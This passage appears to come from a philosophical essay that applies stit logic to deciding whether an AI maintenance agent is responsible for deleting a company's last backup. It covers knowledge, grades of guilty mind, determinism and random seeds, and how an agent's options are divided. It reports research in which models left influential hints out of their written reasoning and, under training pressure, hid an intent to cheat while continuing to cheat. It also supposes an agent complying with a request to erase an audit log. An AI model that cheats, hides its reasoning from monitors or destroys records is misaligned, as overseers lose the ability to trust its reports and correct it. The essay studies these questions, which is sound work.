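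Betting on heads always wins when the bettor can see that the coin shows heads. When the coin is hidden, the same type of bet loses if the coin shows tails, so the bettor does not see to the win in this stronger sense.

Duijf and colleagues attribute the problem to the models, not to Broersen's formula. If knowledge concerns only moments, no agent can know which of its options it is taking. They redefine the links so that an agent cannot tell two pairs apart only if it could not tell them apart before and it performs the same type of action in both. With this change, the simple formula gives the right answers.

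| Formula | Visible coin | Hidden coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K◇[α]W | True | True |
| ◇K[α]W, if the bettor cannot know which bet it is making | False | False |
| ◇[α kstit: W] | True | False |
| ◇K[α]W, if the bettor knows which bet it is making | True | False |

Duijf and colleagues also prove in general that, under Horty and Pacuit's conditions, an agent sees to something in the kstit sense exactly when, in the redrawn model, it knows that it sees to it. The finished model therefore doesn't need action types, but the redrawing still uses them to decide which acts look the same to the agent. Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, describes the debate over the right formula as still open.

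Both approaches usually assume that agents have the same types of action available in situations they cannot tell apart. Duijf and colleagues doubt that this is always reasonable, since people sometimes don't know what they can do. The assumption also fails for an AI agent that does not know whether it has permission to delete a folder and can knowingly do no more than send the command.

### What should someone who cannot see the coin do?

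Horty's three coin puzzles show why this matters for obligations. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, give the payoffs, in euros:

| Puzzle | Correct bet | Wrong bet | No bet | What the player ought to do, given what the player knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | No duty either way |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Not bet |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Bet, on either side |

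The last column differs from the results of Horty's earlier theory, in which an agent ought to do whatever all its best options at the actual moment have in common. Under that theory, the best option in puzzle 1 is always the correct bet, so the player knows they ought to gamble, even though they could take a safe 5 euros. In puzzle 2, the correct bet and not betting are equally good, so the player has no duty to avoid a pointless risk. In puzzle 3, the player knows they ought to win but cannot knowingly do so.

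Ramírez Abarca and Broersen keep the older rule for what an agent *objectively* ought to do and add a subjective one. The subjective rule discards an option only if another is at least as good in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from its actual one, and better in at least one of them. This rule gives the answers in the last column.

In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) points out that the Miners Paradox has almost the same structure as puzzle 1. Ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and a rescuer does not know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. On the older theory, the rescuer knows that they ought to block a shaft, which would be terrible advice.

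### Knowingly doing and the guilty mind

An agent **knowingly** sees to A if it knows that its choice guarantees A (K[α]A), and **unknowingly** sees to A if its choice guarantees A but it doesn't know this. Broersen observes that people do far more things unknowingly than knowingly. For example, sending an email is guaranteed to have many effects that the sender never thinks about.

Knowing the outcome is not enough either if the agent has no choice. In *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, Broersen (2009) describes a person who is thrown off a high building and survives by landing on a passer-by, who dies. The falling person may know exactly what is about to happen, but commits no guilty act.

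Most legal systems also require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. Broersen takes five grades of guilty mind from American law and links each to a kind of obligation that an agent can break only in that state of mind. His descriptions translate roughly into the symbols below. Here A is an unlawful outcome that was not already settled, ⟨α⟩A means that the agent's choice leaves A possible, and R stands for what a reasonable agent in the same position would have known.

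| Grade | Excuse that no longer works | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purposefully | None of those below | Needs a further operator for intention |
| Knowingly | "I meant no harm" | K[α]A |
| Recklessly | "I wasn't sure it would happen" | A ∧ K⟨α⟩A |
| Negligently | "I didn't realize" | [α]A ∧ ¬K[α]A ∧ R[α]A |
| Strict liability | Any excuse about the agent's state of mind | [α]A |

Broersen leaves out purpose because his logic has no goals or intentions. Ramírez Abarca adds intentions and distinguishes three categories of responsibility: causal (the agent brought the outcome about), informational (it did so knowingly) and motivational (it did so knowingly and intentionally).

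Recklessness is the hardest grade to capture. The maintenance agent satisfies the formula if it knows that compression is risky and loses the backup by compressing it. But it also does so if it leaves the folder alone on a night when the disk fails, because it knows that disks can fail. The law avoids this result because its test for recklessness includes whether a law-abiding person would have refrained.

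The formula also misses an agent that suspects the folder is the only backup and deletes it anyway. For all this agent knows, another copy exists and deleting the folder cannot destroy the last backup, so it does not *know* that it is taking a risk. Weakening the formula to "for all the agent knows, A might happen" would cover this agent, but it would also count an agent as reckless when it had never considered the possibility. The logic of knowledge does not distinguish suspecting something from never having considered it, since neither rules anything out.

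*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and adds a duty to choose whatever has the best expected result given those beliefs. In its example, an anesthetist relies on a chart that wrongly implies the patient has an empty stomach, and the anesthetic kills the patient. The anesthetist caused the death but is not to blame, because the false belief was justified.

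Suppose freeing the disk space is worth 1 to the company and its last backup is worth 1,000. If we ignore the small risk of disk failure, deleting the folder is better than leaving it alone when the chance that it is the only backup is below 1 in 1,000. An agent with a reliable-looking inventory that lists two other copies might reasonably put that chance at 1 in 10,000. Given its beliefs, it ought to delete the folder, even if the inventory is wrong.

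### What a language model can know from its context

A language model's context is all the text the scaffold sends it in one call. The model's response depends only on this text and on what the model learned in training. So if two situations produce the same context, the same model with the same settings gives each possible command the same probability in both, apart from tiny rounding differences.

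Suppose the maintenance agent looks after 100 servers. Each has a folder called "tmp_old" that nobody has opened for over a year. On 98 servers the folder holds a spare copy of a backup, and on the other 2 it holds the only copy. The model's context is identical on all 100 servers, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to deleting the folder, 0.2 to compressing it and 0.1 to leaving it alone.

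The agent deletes about 70 of the folders, and on average 1.4 of those hold an only copy. Each time it deletes an only copy, it deliberatively sees to the loss of the company's last backup, but it does so unknowingly. It knowingly deletes only a folder called "tmp_old". If it happens to leave an only copy alone, it hasn't knowingly spared that backup either. No change to the sampling settings would make it spare the 2 folders that hold only copies and delete the other 98, because nothing in its context distinguishes them.

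For an agent like this, the text of a command is a natural action type. "Delete tmp_old" is the same command on every server, although its effects differ. The agent cannot tell from its context whether it will delete or compress the folder until the software has sampled the command and added it to the text. This is close to the change that Duijf and colleagues made to the coin models.

Different contexts lead to different grades, even though the agent deletes an only copy each time:

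| What the context contained | Grade that seems to fit |
| --- | --- |
| A note that the folder holds the only backup | Knowingly |
| A warning that the folder might hold the only backup | Recklessly, in the ordinary sense |
| A folder called "backup" and a tool for finding other copies, which the agent did not use | Negligently, if a reasonable operator would have checked |
| A reliable-looking but false inventory listing two other copies | Strict liability only |

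When an agent could have found something out with a search tool but didn't use it, its ignorance is partly its own doing. An agent can also lose knowledge it once had. If the note about the backup was in the context at midnight but the scaffold then cut it to save room, the model cannot use it at 2 a.m., even though the company's records would still show that "the agent" had received the warning.

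The model can know no more about the night's events than its context implies, and it may know less. By the definition of K, agents know everything that follows logically from what they know. If one line of the context lists every backup folder and another, thousands of lines later, reports that all but one are empty, then the remaining folder holds the only backup, but a real model might easily miss this.

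### What could show that the model knew?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the maintenance agent wrote "this is the only copy" just before deleting the folder, that would be strong evidence that it had taken in the fact. The absence of such a statement would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because models can leave out information that influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

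Training can make written reasoning even less reliable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalized a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. An investigator should therefore find out how a model was trained before treating the absence of a stated intention as evidence that it had none.

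Changing the information the agent is given is often a better test. Chen and colleagues knew the models had used the hints because adding a hint changed the answers. The company could rerun the maintenance agent many times from the same context, changing only "other copies: none" to "other copies: two". If the agent deletes the folder in 5% of runs with the original line and 60% with the new one, the line clearly affects what it does. This is good evidence of how the agent tends to behave, though it can't prove what happened in the single run that lost the backup.

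A result of 60% in both conditions would be harder to interpret, because the model may have overlooked the line or may have registered it and given it no weight. Overlooking the line would be ignorance and disregarding it would be closer to recklessness, but the agent's behavior would be the same. Asking the model how many other copies exist could help, but a correct answer would show only that it can find the fact when asked.

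Researchers can also look for the fact in the model's internal activity, usually by training a simple classifier to read that activity. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) did this with three open models that answered factual questions. The classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' own output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

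So a model can hold information that has almost no effect on what it does. If a classifier found "only copy" in the maintenance agent's internal activity, the company would have reason to think the model had represented that fact. The company would still need to rerun the agent with the fact changed to learn whether it affected the delete command.

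## Can a deterministic program have real alternatives?

When the company reruns the maintenance agent from the same context, sampling produces a mixture of commands, but the randomness is usually only apparent. *AI doesn't have free will, not sure about humans* points out that language models typically use pseudo-random numbers, which a program calculates from a starting number called the seed. With the same inputs, seed and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the model produces the same output, apart from occasional rounding differences.

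This is awkward for the freedom condition. Suppose tonight's context and seed guaranteed that the agent would delete the folder at 2 a.m. The world may still branch, since the disk may or may not fail next week, but the agent has only one choice cell. An agent with one choice cell never deliberatively sees to anything. The Chellas stit would still attribute the loss to the agent, but only because it attributes everything settled to every agent.

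A truly random seed is of limited help because it puts the branching too early. If the software takes its seed at midnight from a device that measures physical noise, the tree branches then, before the agent has found the folder, and the command is already settled by 2 a.m. Using a fresh physical draw for every token would put the branching at the right time, but it would still be unclear whether the result was a choice or an accident.

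Belnap's followers can't easily dismiss this, because they take the branches to be real possibilities in the world. Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, connects the deliberative stit with libertarianism, the view that free agency requires an undetermined future. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is an influential defense of that view. On this argument, we can't properly attribute an outcome to an agent if events outside the agent's control had already settled it, and in a deterministic world such events would have settled everything.

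The freedom condition requires much less than free will. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, likewise distinguish freedom of choice, which they find in stit's independence assumption, from freedom of will and freedom of action. But most work on whether a program could have done otherwise is about free will, so that work is the place to look for an answer.

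### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List thinks a deterministic program can have real alternatives. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will:

| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Intentional agency | The system acts toward goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires |
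| Alternative possibilities | There are different courses of action it could take |
| Causal control | Those beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions |

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three, and a sleepwalker does not. List judges whether a machine meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it that way. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything we can usefully and extensively predict this way. List treats successful explanation only as evidence, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

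His evidence that AI systems could have beliefs comes from other researchers. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that accurate beliefs about the world would help a model predict text, so training may well produce them. Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models represent places and dates consistently across different prompts, and that individual neurons encode coordinates.

List argues that if the best explanation of a system treats it as an intentional agent, that explanation already includes other actions the system could have taken. When we explain an action by someone's beliefs and goals, we assume that the person had several options, evaluated them and chose one. For example, political scientists who explain why people voted for one party assume that those people could have voted for another. Questions about machines often have the same form, such as why a self-driving car drove through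 a junction instead of stopping.

Causal control requires that the agent would not have acted without the mental state, and that it would have acted again with the same state in similar circumstances. When I raise my arm to vote yes, my intention to vote yes meets both requirements. The exact pattern of firing neurons is too detailed to meet the first, because I would still have raised my arm if the pattern had been slightly different.

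Unlike List, Martela (2025) claims in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some current systems have free will. He attributes "functional free will" to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a means of acting. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone called Spitenik, and concluded that both seem to meet all three conditions. He reasons that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them. List agrees with most of this but dislikes the word "functional", since it may suggest a lesser version of something physical. He thinks free will exists only at the level at which we describe agents.

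### How a coarse description can branch

That last point is also List's answer to determinism. We can describe a computer finely, by the state of every logic gate (its micro-state), or coarsely, by what it represents and is trying to do (its macro-state). What is possible given the micro-state may differ from what is possible given the macro-state.

A toy program with four micro-states is enough to show this. Every hour it moves to the next state by a fixed rule. In states 1 and 2 the disk is nearly full, and in states 3 and 4 it has room.

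| Micro-state now | Micro-state in an hour | Macro-state now | Macro-state in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | Nearly full | Nearly full |
| 2 | 3 | Nearly full | Has room |
| 3 | 4 | Has room | Has room |
| 4 | 1 | Has room | Nearly full |

Each micro-state has exactly one successor, so the program is deterministic at that level. The coarse state "nearly full" has two possible successors because it includes state 1, from which the program waits, and state 2, from which it clears some space. Both descriptions of the program are correct.

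For the maintenance agent, the micro-state includes the seed, while the macro-state covers only what the agent is trying to do and what it has read. Many seeds fit the same macro-state, and depending on the seed, the agent deletes the folder, compresses it, or leaves it alone. If we build the tree from macro-states, these commands fall into different choice cells, and deleting the folder can meet the freedom condition.

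A follower of Belnap might reply that this is just ignorance. The toy program partly supports this reply. Anyone who remembers the previous hour can predict the next one, because two hours of "nearly full" always lead to "has room", so the branching disappears once the coarse description includes a little history. A real random-number generator has far more states, and no ordinary log of the agent's past commands would reveal the next draw. But this only makes prediction harder, which is awkward for a theory that treats the alternatives as real.

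### Are these alternatives too cheap?

Almost any deterministic device has more than one possible outcome if we describe it coarsely enough. If we say only that a pocket calculator is adding two numbers, its answer could be any sum, but nobody thinks it could have answered 4 + 4 with 9.

For List, branching is not enough to credit a system with choices. Seeing it as a choosing agent must also explain it clearly better than a description that leaves choice out. He excludes a chess computer that picks the move with the highest score, because a rule that takes each position to the next describes it just as well. A thermostat fails for the same reason. But List admits that if we need the chess program's scoring function to state the rule, we may not have removed choice from the description.

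In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, Maier holds that an agent has free will if it faces several options and makes effective choices among them, and this description must be true, not just useful. The objection that a program can only do what its programmers told it to do seems right for a calculator, but AlphaZero, Google's program for chess, Go and other games, runs largely on neural networks that derived their patterns from data. If that still counts as programming, Maier argues, our brains are probably programmed too. He therefore sees AlphaZero as a plausible candidate for free will, while List's very similar theory excludes a chess computer.

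List and Maier may have different kinds of program in mind. List's chess computer always plays the same move in the same position. Maier notes that AlphaZero may not, and that a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. In the computer scientist's sense of "deterministic", where the same input always gives the same output, AlphaZero and the chatbot are not deterministic, even if the physical world is. This is true only if we don't count the random seed as part of the input. If we do, AlphaZero looks much more like List's chess computer.

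List's exclusion also seems to depend on what people find easy to explain. He would credit a system with choices if its complexity makes other explanations "practically infeasible". Suppose researchers discover a short mechanical account of why the maintenance agent deletes folders. The agent would not have changed, but the reason for crediting it with alternatives would be gone. List can reply that explanations are only evidence, so the discovery would show that the agent never had alternatives. That reply is consistent, but it means nobody can be confident about a program's alternatives until the research is done.

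Causal control is easier to establish, because the company can test it by rerunning the agent with one fact changed. But the thermostat also passes this test, since it turns on the heating when someone raises the target temperature, so only the comparison of explanations excludes it.

For the narrower purpose of attribution, it may do little harm to count alternatives that exist only under a coarse description, as long as the investigator describes everything equally coarsely. It would be unfair to say that the agent had no alternative because of its random seed, but call the disk failure chance by ignoring the exact wear on the disk's bearings. Both could have gone differently under a coarse description, though perhaps neither could under a sufficiently detailed one.

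### Does the future have to be open?

Incompatibilists think that determinism rules out real alternatives, however the system is described. Maier borrows an idea from one of them, the philosopher Helen Steward, and extends it to machines. When a dolphin picks one of several routes, it settles which way it goes, whereas a rock rolling down a hill settles nothing. Steward's own view is stricter, because she holds that nobody can settle what is already settled, and in a deterministic world everything would be. By that standard, the agent did not settle whether to issue the delete command, because the seed had already settled it.

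Robert Kane, in a chapter of Müller's volume, holds that determinism is incompatible with free will but not with action. Acting, in his basic sense, means guiding behavior toward a goal according to a plan, and adjusting both in response to feedback. Kane thinks this could happen in a deterministic world, whereas Belnap's theory requires indeterminism for any kind of action. But Kane thinks determinism would prevent anyone from being the ultimate source of their own purposes.

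A maintenance agent that tries one command, reads the error message and tries another would therefore act in Kane's basic sense, even with a fixed seed. It would not have free will, because its purposes come from its training and the company's instructions. This distinction suits the case of the lost backup, because the company wants to know what the agent did, not whether it formed its own character. But an agent can guide its behavior toward a goal without making any difference to the outcome, so Kane's basic sense of action still needs something like the freedom condition to handle a case where the disk had already failed.

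Others look for agency in physical chance. *Can a quantum system have agency?* (Schmidtke, 2025) introduces a book by Müller and the physicist Hans Briegel, who see the indeterminism of quantum physics as key to genuine agency and ask whether AI agents could have such agency. In their model, projective simulation, an agent responds to a situation by taking a random walk through its memories. Rewards make the steps that led to a successful action more likely next time, so the agent's own history shapes the probabilities of the walk.

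If agency requires physical chance, an engineer could turn a program into an agent by replacing its pseudo-random numbers with numbers from a quantum device, and the program's behavior might not reveal the change. That may be acceptable in a theory of free will, but it would be strange for an inquiry into a lost backup to depend on the source of the program's random numbers.

*The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025) argues that chance makes a choice less attributable to the agent. It questions why anyone would want the power to act against what their character, desires and deliberation determine, since such a power would separate people from their choices.

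### Does attribution need alternatives at all?

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if they had no alternative. In a typical example, a hidden controller wants a man to vote a certain way and will interfere with his brain if he shows any sign of doing otherwise. The man votes that way for his own reasons, and the controller does nothing. He could not have voted differently, but the vote still seems to be his own doing.

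In a software version, a script intercepts the maintenance agent's command and replaces it with a delete command unless it already is one. The agent sends a delete command, so the script does nothing. The loss would have happened whatever command the agent sent, so the deliberative stit does not attribute the loss to the agent. At most, the agent saw to it that the delete command came from the agent rather than the script.

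Halpern's definition of actual causation gives a more natural answer. It lets us hold fixed that the script did nothing and ask what would have happened if the agent had left the folder alone. The backup would have survived, so the agent's command caused the loss. This works even if the model is deterministic and the agent could not have sent a different command. But the definition applies to a disk too, so it doesn't distinguish choices from other causes.

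Dennett argues that a free choice doesn't require alternatives. His example is Martin Luther, who refused to withdraw his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church and allegedly said he could do no other. We still regard Luther's refusal as a free choice. List replies that Luther was capable of acting otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

This seems right about Luther but is harder to apply to a model that, after training, gives practically no probability to revealing a customer's password. The model may be able to reveal the password but have values that rule it out, or it may be like the calculator, which would answer 9 only if somebody rewired it. To tell these apart, List must already know whether the model has goals and whether they explain the refusal.

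### The model that complied 3 times in 100

Suppose someone asks the maintenance agent to erase an audit log, a request it is supposed to refuse. The model has a 97% probability of refusing and a 3% probability of complying, and on this run it complied. Was that the agent's own doing?

In a thought experiment by van Inwagen, God rewinds the world many times to the moment before an undetermined choice. If the agent refuses in about 970 of 1,000 replays and complies in about 30, it starts to look as though each result just happens to the agent. With a program, an engineer can run these replays as an ordinary test by restoring the context and changing the seed.

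We can fit the random draw into a stit model in three ways. We can treat it as chance, which belongs to nature. We can treat it as part of the agent, like a process in a person's brain. Or we can treat the probabilities as the agent's contribution, while the draw only determines which result occurs.

| What we take the draw to be | The agent's choice cells, given the request | Was the compliance its doing? | Would a refusal have been? |
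| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | One, containing both replies | No | No |
| Part of the agent | Two, one for each reply | Yes | Yes |
| A draw from probabilities that are the agent's | One, with fixed probabilities | No, only the 3% chance of it | No, only the 97% chance of it |

Chance alone can't explain the 970 refusals, because the model's training is the reason there are so many. If the draw were only chance, the agent would deserve neither blame for complying nor credit for refusing.

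Treating the draw as part of the agent avoids this problem, and Kane's work offers some support for doing so. He describes a husband who swings his arm down on a glass table to break it, though chance events in his nerves make it undetermined whether he will succeed. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance did it. But the husband was trying to break the table, and chance was only an obstacle, whereas we don't know that anything in the model was aiming at compliance when it complied. Kane also requires that a free agent be able to go either way on purpose and for reasons, and an outcome with a 3% chance may well be an accident instead.

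The two replies also fare differently under List's conditions, although he does not discuss such a case. Both replies are possible at the coarse level. Causal control requires that the same state would lead to the same action in similar circumstances. The refusal comes close to meeting this requirement, because the model refuses on 97% of draws. The compliance falls far short, because the model would have refused with almost any other seed. The seed made the difference, and it represents nothing the agent believes or wants.

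This favors saying that only the probabilities belong to the agent. Broersen's operator for chance of success fits that view, because with a threshold of 0.9 the agent sees to a refusal but not to compliance. The view also sensibly implies that the model is as unsafe on the runs where it refuses as on those where it complies. But the freedom condition is again a problem, because fixing the request and the weights also fixes the probabilities, and the agent could not have made them 99% and 1% instead. We still need a coarser description, or a comparison with other requests, to say that the agent had an alternative.

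The probabilities also depend partly on a setting called temperature, which developers use to make them more or less sharply peaked without changing the model's weights. If a single token decides between the two replies, halving the temperature reduces the chance of compliance from 3% to about 0.1%, and doubling it raises the chance to about 15%. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same weights always produce a refusal.

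Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, concludes from the deliberate use of randomness that a chatbot's varying answers reflect decisions made during development rather than any agency of its own. The effect of temperature supports his view as far as the size of the risk is concerned. But it doesn't follow that the developers chose this particular reply, just as a casino doesn't choose where the ball lands by deciding how its roulette wheels work. Rehak's argument makes the developers answerable for allowing a 3% chance, but it doesn't settle how far the other causes of that 3%, such as the model's reading of the request, belong to the agent.

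### Letting chance break a tie

Sometimes it is reasonable to leave a decision to chance. If the maintenance agent has to delete one of two identical spare copies, a random draw is as good a method as any, and it seems natural to say that the agent deleted the copy, whichever one the draw picks.

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, studied how AI systems break ties, using groups of neural networks that vote on how to classify something. If the vote is split evenly between "dog" and "cat", the system can choose the animal that was more common in its training data, or compare how confident the networks were. If that fails, it can choose at random or use an arbitrary rule, such as following the network with the lowest index number. An arbitrary rule gives the same result every time, whereas a random choice is unpredictable. By that definition, a language model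 with a fixed seed breaks ties arbitrarily, not randomly.

Swanepoel and Corks argue that none of these methods is enough for full agency. They rely on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between chicken and fish on a flight but not for choosing a career. Someone equally drawn to philosophy and the trapeze can *make* a love of sequins the reason for choosing the trapeze, and so take a stand on what kind of person to be. A manager with two equally good applicants might likewise decide that one applicant's debating club membership will count. In their view, current AI cannot create reasons in this way.

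Their examples are classifiers, which never state reasons. A language-model agent might write "I'll keep the copy on the newer disk" and then run a command that does so. That looks more like Chang's example, although the sentence itself came from a series of draws and may not have determined the command.

Agents can sensibly use chance to break ties, but that is no reason to attribute the compliance to this agent, because its options were split 97% to 3%. A draw between equal options never goes against the agent's own assessment, and the draw that led to compliance did.

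The answer may change as the run continues. The 3% is the combined probability of all the replies in which the model complies, and each reply consists of many draws. Suppose the unlucky draw came at the start, when the model produced "Sure" instead of "Sorry". With "Sure" in its context, the model might then have a 99% probability of continuing to comply. The rest of the reply would meet List's requirement for control, because the model would nearly always continue to comply whatever the later draws were. If an agent goes on to make a dozen tool calls, with a real chance to stop before each, it is hard to excuse the agent by attributing everything it did to one random number.

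## What counts as an option for an AI system?

An agent that makes a dozen tool calls may have made one choice or twelve, depending on how we divide up what it could have done. Stit theory has no rule for this division, so whoever builds the model has to supply the choice cells. Given those cells, the reliability and freedom conditions determine whether the outcome is attributable to the agent.

How we divide histories into options can change what an agent sees to. Suppose the maintenance agent has just two options, running a clean-up command and doing nothing. Running a clean-up command covers both deleting and compressing, so it doesn't guarantee the loss of the backup, and an agent that deletes the folder doesn't see to the loss. If deleting is a separate option, the agent does see to the loss. Splitting an option into smaller ones never removes a guarantee and often creates new ones.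 If every option contained only one history, the agent would see to everything that happened and was not already settled, including a disk failure.

### Cars with a short list of maneuvers

The division into options is easiest to defend when engineers have already made it. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) used stit logic to study rules that Intel's Mobileye division had proposed for self-driving cars. In one of their models, a car behind a slower one has two choice cells: stay in its lane, or move into the oncoming lane to pass. These choices match how the software is built, because such cars typically have a logical planner that picks a maneuver and a motion planner that carries it out. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas analyze only the logical planner. They accept that their model could be refined, but they care more about making it useful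 than about including every detail.

One of Mobileye's rules is not to hit anyone from behind. If this means that the car must see to it that no such collision happens, the duty still applies when a collision has become unavoidable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore restate it: the car must see to it that it does not deliberatively see to a collision. Once a collision is certain, the freedom condition fails and the car can't break the rule. They also found a gap in Mobileye's rules, which make a car answerable only for collisions that involve it. The rules therefore allow a car to choose not to refrain from setting off an accident between two others, for example by swerving across two lanes. Under the deliberative stit, choosing not to refrain from something is the same as doing it, so the rules allow the car to bring about the accident.

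In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the same two researchers checked a controller for joining and leaving a highway. A reckless driver could hit the car in almost any situation, so no maneuver guaranteed avoiding a collision, even in the next step. They then changed the model so that the car could either yield or not yield, and a crash could happen only if it did not yield and the other driver was aggressive. In this model, yielding guaranteed no collision in the next step. Much of the improvement came from leaving out ways other drivers could cause a crash, so what a maneuver guarantees can depend on the modeler even when there are few maneuvers.

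Their later work deals with programs that learn by trial and error. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a drone carrying hazardous material to a hospital. Each of its four moves works 70% of the time and otherwise sends the drone in one of the other directions. No move guarantees where the drone ends up, so its duties concern probabilities, such as ensuring at least a 75% chance of avoiding a playground. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) considers how a program can learn to maximize its reward while meeting a duty stated in this logic.

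### Tokens, tool calls and plans

A language-model agent has far more options than a short list could hold. If the model can produce 100,000 different tokens, a message of 50 tokens can take (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ forms. Most of these are gibberish and many of the rest do the same thing, but that still leaves a great many distinct, useful options. For example, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that can install software, run arbitrary commands and change their own configuration.

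Researchers who train AI agents must decide what counts as an action before they can determine which actions deserve credit for a success. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys this work and finds two definitions. Each token is an action when a model solves a problem in one response, while an agent's whole response in a turn is an action when it works over many turns. *GEAR* (2026), however, treats each token as an action even in runs with many tool calls.

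Dividing the maintenance agent's output by token puts its choice in the wrong place. Suppose again that the model has a 0.7 probability of deleting the folder, 0.2 of compressing it and 0.1 of leaving it alone. Before the model writes anything, the company has a 72.1% chance of losing the backup (0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.01). Suppose also that the scaffold runs a command as soon as the model closes the quotation marks around it. The other figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

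| Text so far | Chance that the company loses the backup |
| --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 72.1% |
| "delete | 97.0% |
| "delete tmp | 99.0% |
| "delete tmp_old | 99.9% |
| "delete tmp_old" | 100% |

Only the closing quotation mark guarantees the loss. Before writing it, the model could still have added "/cache" and deleted just one harmless subfolder. The deliberative stit therefore attributes the loss to the choice of that mark, even though it raised the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and the word "delete" raised it by about 25 points.

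If we divide by tool call instead, the options are whole commands, and the delete command guarantees the loss. This seems much more natural, because nothing outside the program changes until the scaffold runs a command. But the answer then depends on how the tools are designed. If the delete tool only moves folders to the trash, and the agent empties the trash an hour later as a routine chore, then emptying the trash guarantees the loss.

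A plan is not a choice cell, because the agent can still abandon it. Suppose that at 1:40 a.m. the agent writes that it will clear every folder nobody has opened for a year. Carrying out this plan would destroy the backup, but writing it down doesn't rule out the futures in which the backup survives.

Similar problems arise when researchers assign credit. In an example from *VETTA* (2026), an agent in a simulated home has to look at a book under a desk lamp. The method gives the agent's three turns credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875, with the most for picking up the book. It then adjusts the credit for each word, so in the pickup command "take" gains 0.180 and "from" loses 0.695. These adjustments may help training, but nobody would say that the agent picked up the book despite writing "from". According to *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a common way of averaging over tokens also gives an action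 more weight in training just because it has more words.

Zhang adds that the credit for an action depends on the alternative we compare it with. Compressing the folder carries a 10% risk of losing the backup. That is 9 percentage points worse than leaving the folder alone, 90 points better than deleting it, and about 62 points better than the model's usual mixture of the three. An investigator therefore has to specify the agent's other options as well as the one it took.

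### Actions that take many steps

Logicians model longer actions as strategies, which specify a choice for every moment the agent might reach. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) need strategies because a trained program usually keeps following one policy, while the basic theory covers only the program's present choice.

> **Strategic stit**, [α s-stit: A], is true at m/h if α has a strategy that allows h, and A is true on every history through m that the strategy allows.

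This solves the problem of the quotation mark. When the agent writes "delete", its actual history fits a strategy of writing the whole command, and that strategy guarantees the loss.

Unfortunately, the definition requires only that a suitable strategy exists, not that the agent was following it. Suppose the agent's rule is to delete the folder if the disk is over 95% full at 2 a.m., and the disk turns out to be that full. At midnight this rule didn't guarantee the loss, because the disk might have had room at 2 a.m. But what the agent did also fits the rule "delete the folder whatever happens", which did guarantee the loss, so by this definition the agent was already seeing to the loss at midnight.

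In *Representing Strategies*, Duijf and Broersen (2016) avoid this by judging a sentence relative to the agent's current strategy. On their account, the agent sees to the loss only from 2 a.m., when its actual rule leads to deletion whatever happens next. They also discuss uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart. A language model can follow only uniform strategies, since it can't respond to a difference that is missing from its context.

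None of these operators covers an action that the agent never finishes. People can truly say that Carlos is building a house even if he later gives up. Müller, in *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action* (2005), introduced an operator for "is seeing to it that":

> **[α istit: A]** is true at m/h, given α's current strategy, if (1) A is true on every history that α could reach from m by keeping to the strategy, and (2) A is false on at least one history through m.

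The strategy sets defaults for later choices, but the agent can change them. Müller argues that a choice cell cannot represent this because it covers only one step, while a single history is too specific. Suppose the maintenance agent is working through its list of old folders at 1:50 a.m. and drops the plan at 2:00 after reading a note about the backup. At 1:50 it was in the course of destroying the backup, which a company that wants to learn from near misses would want to know even though the backup survived.

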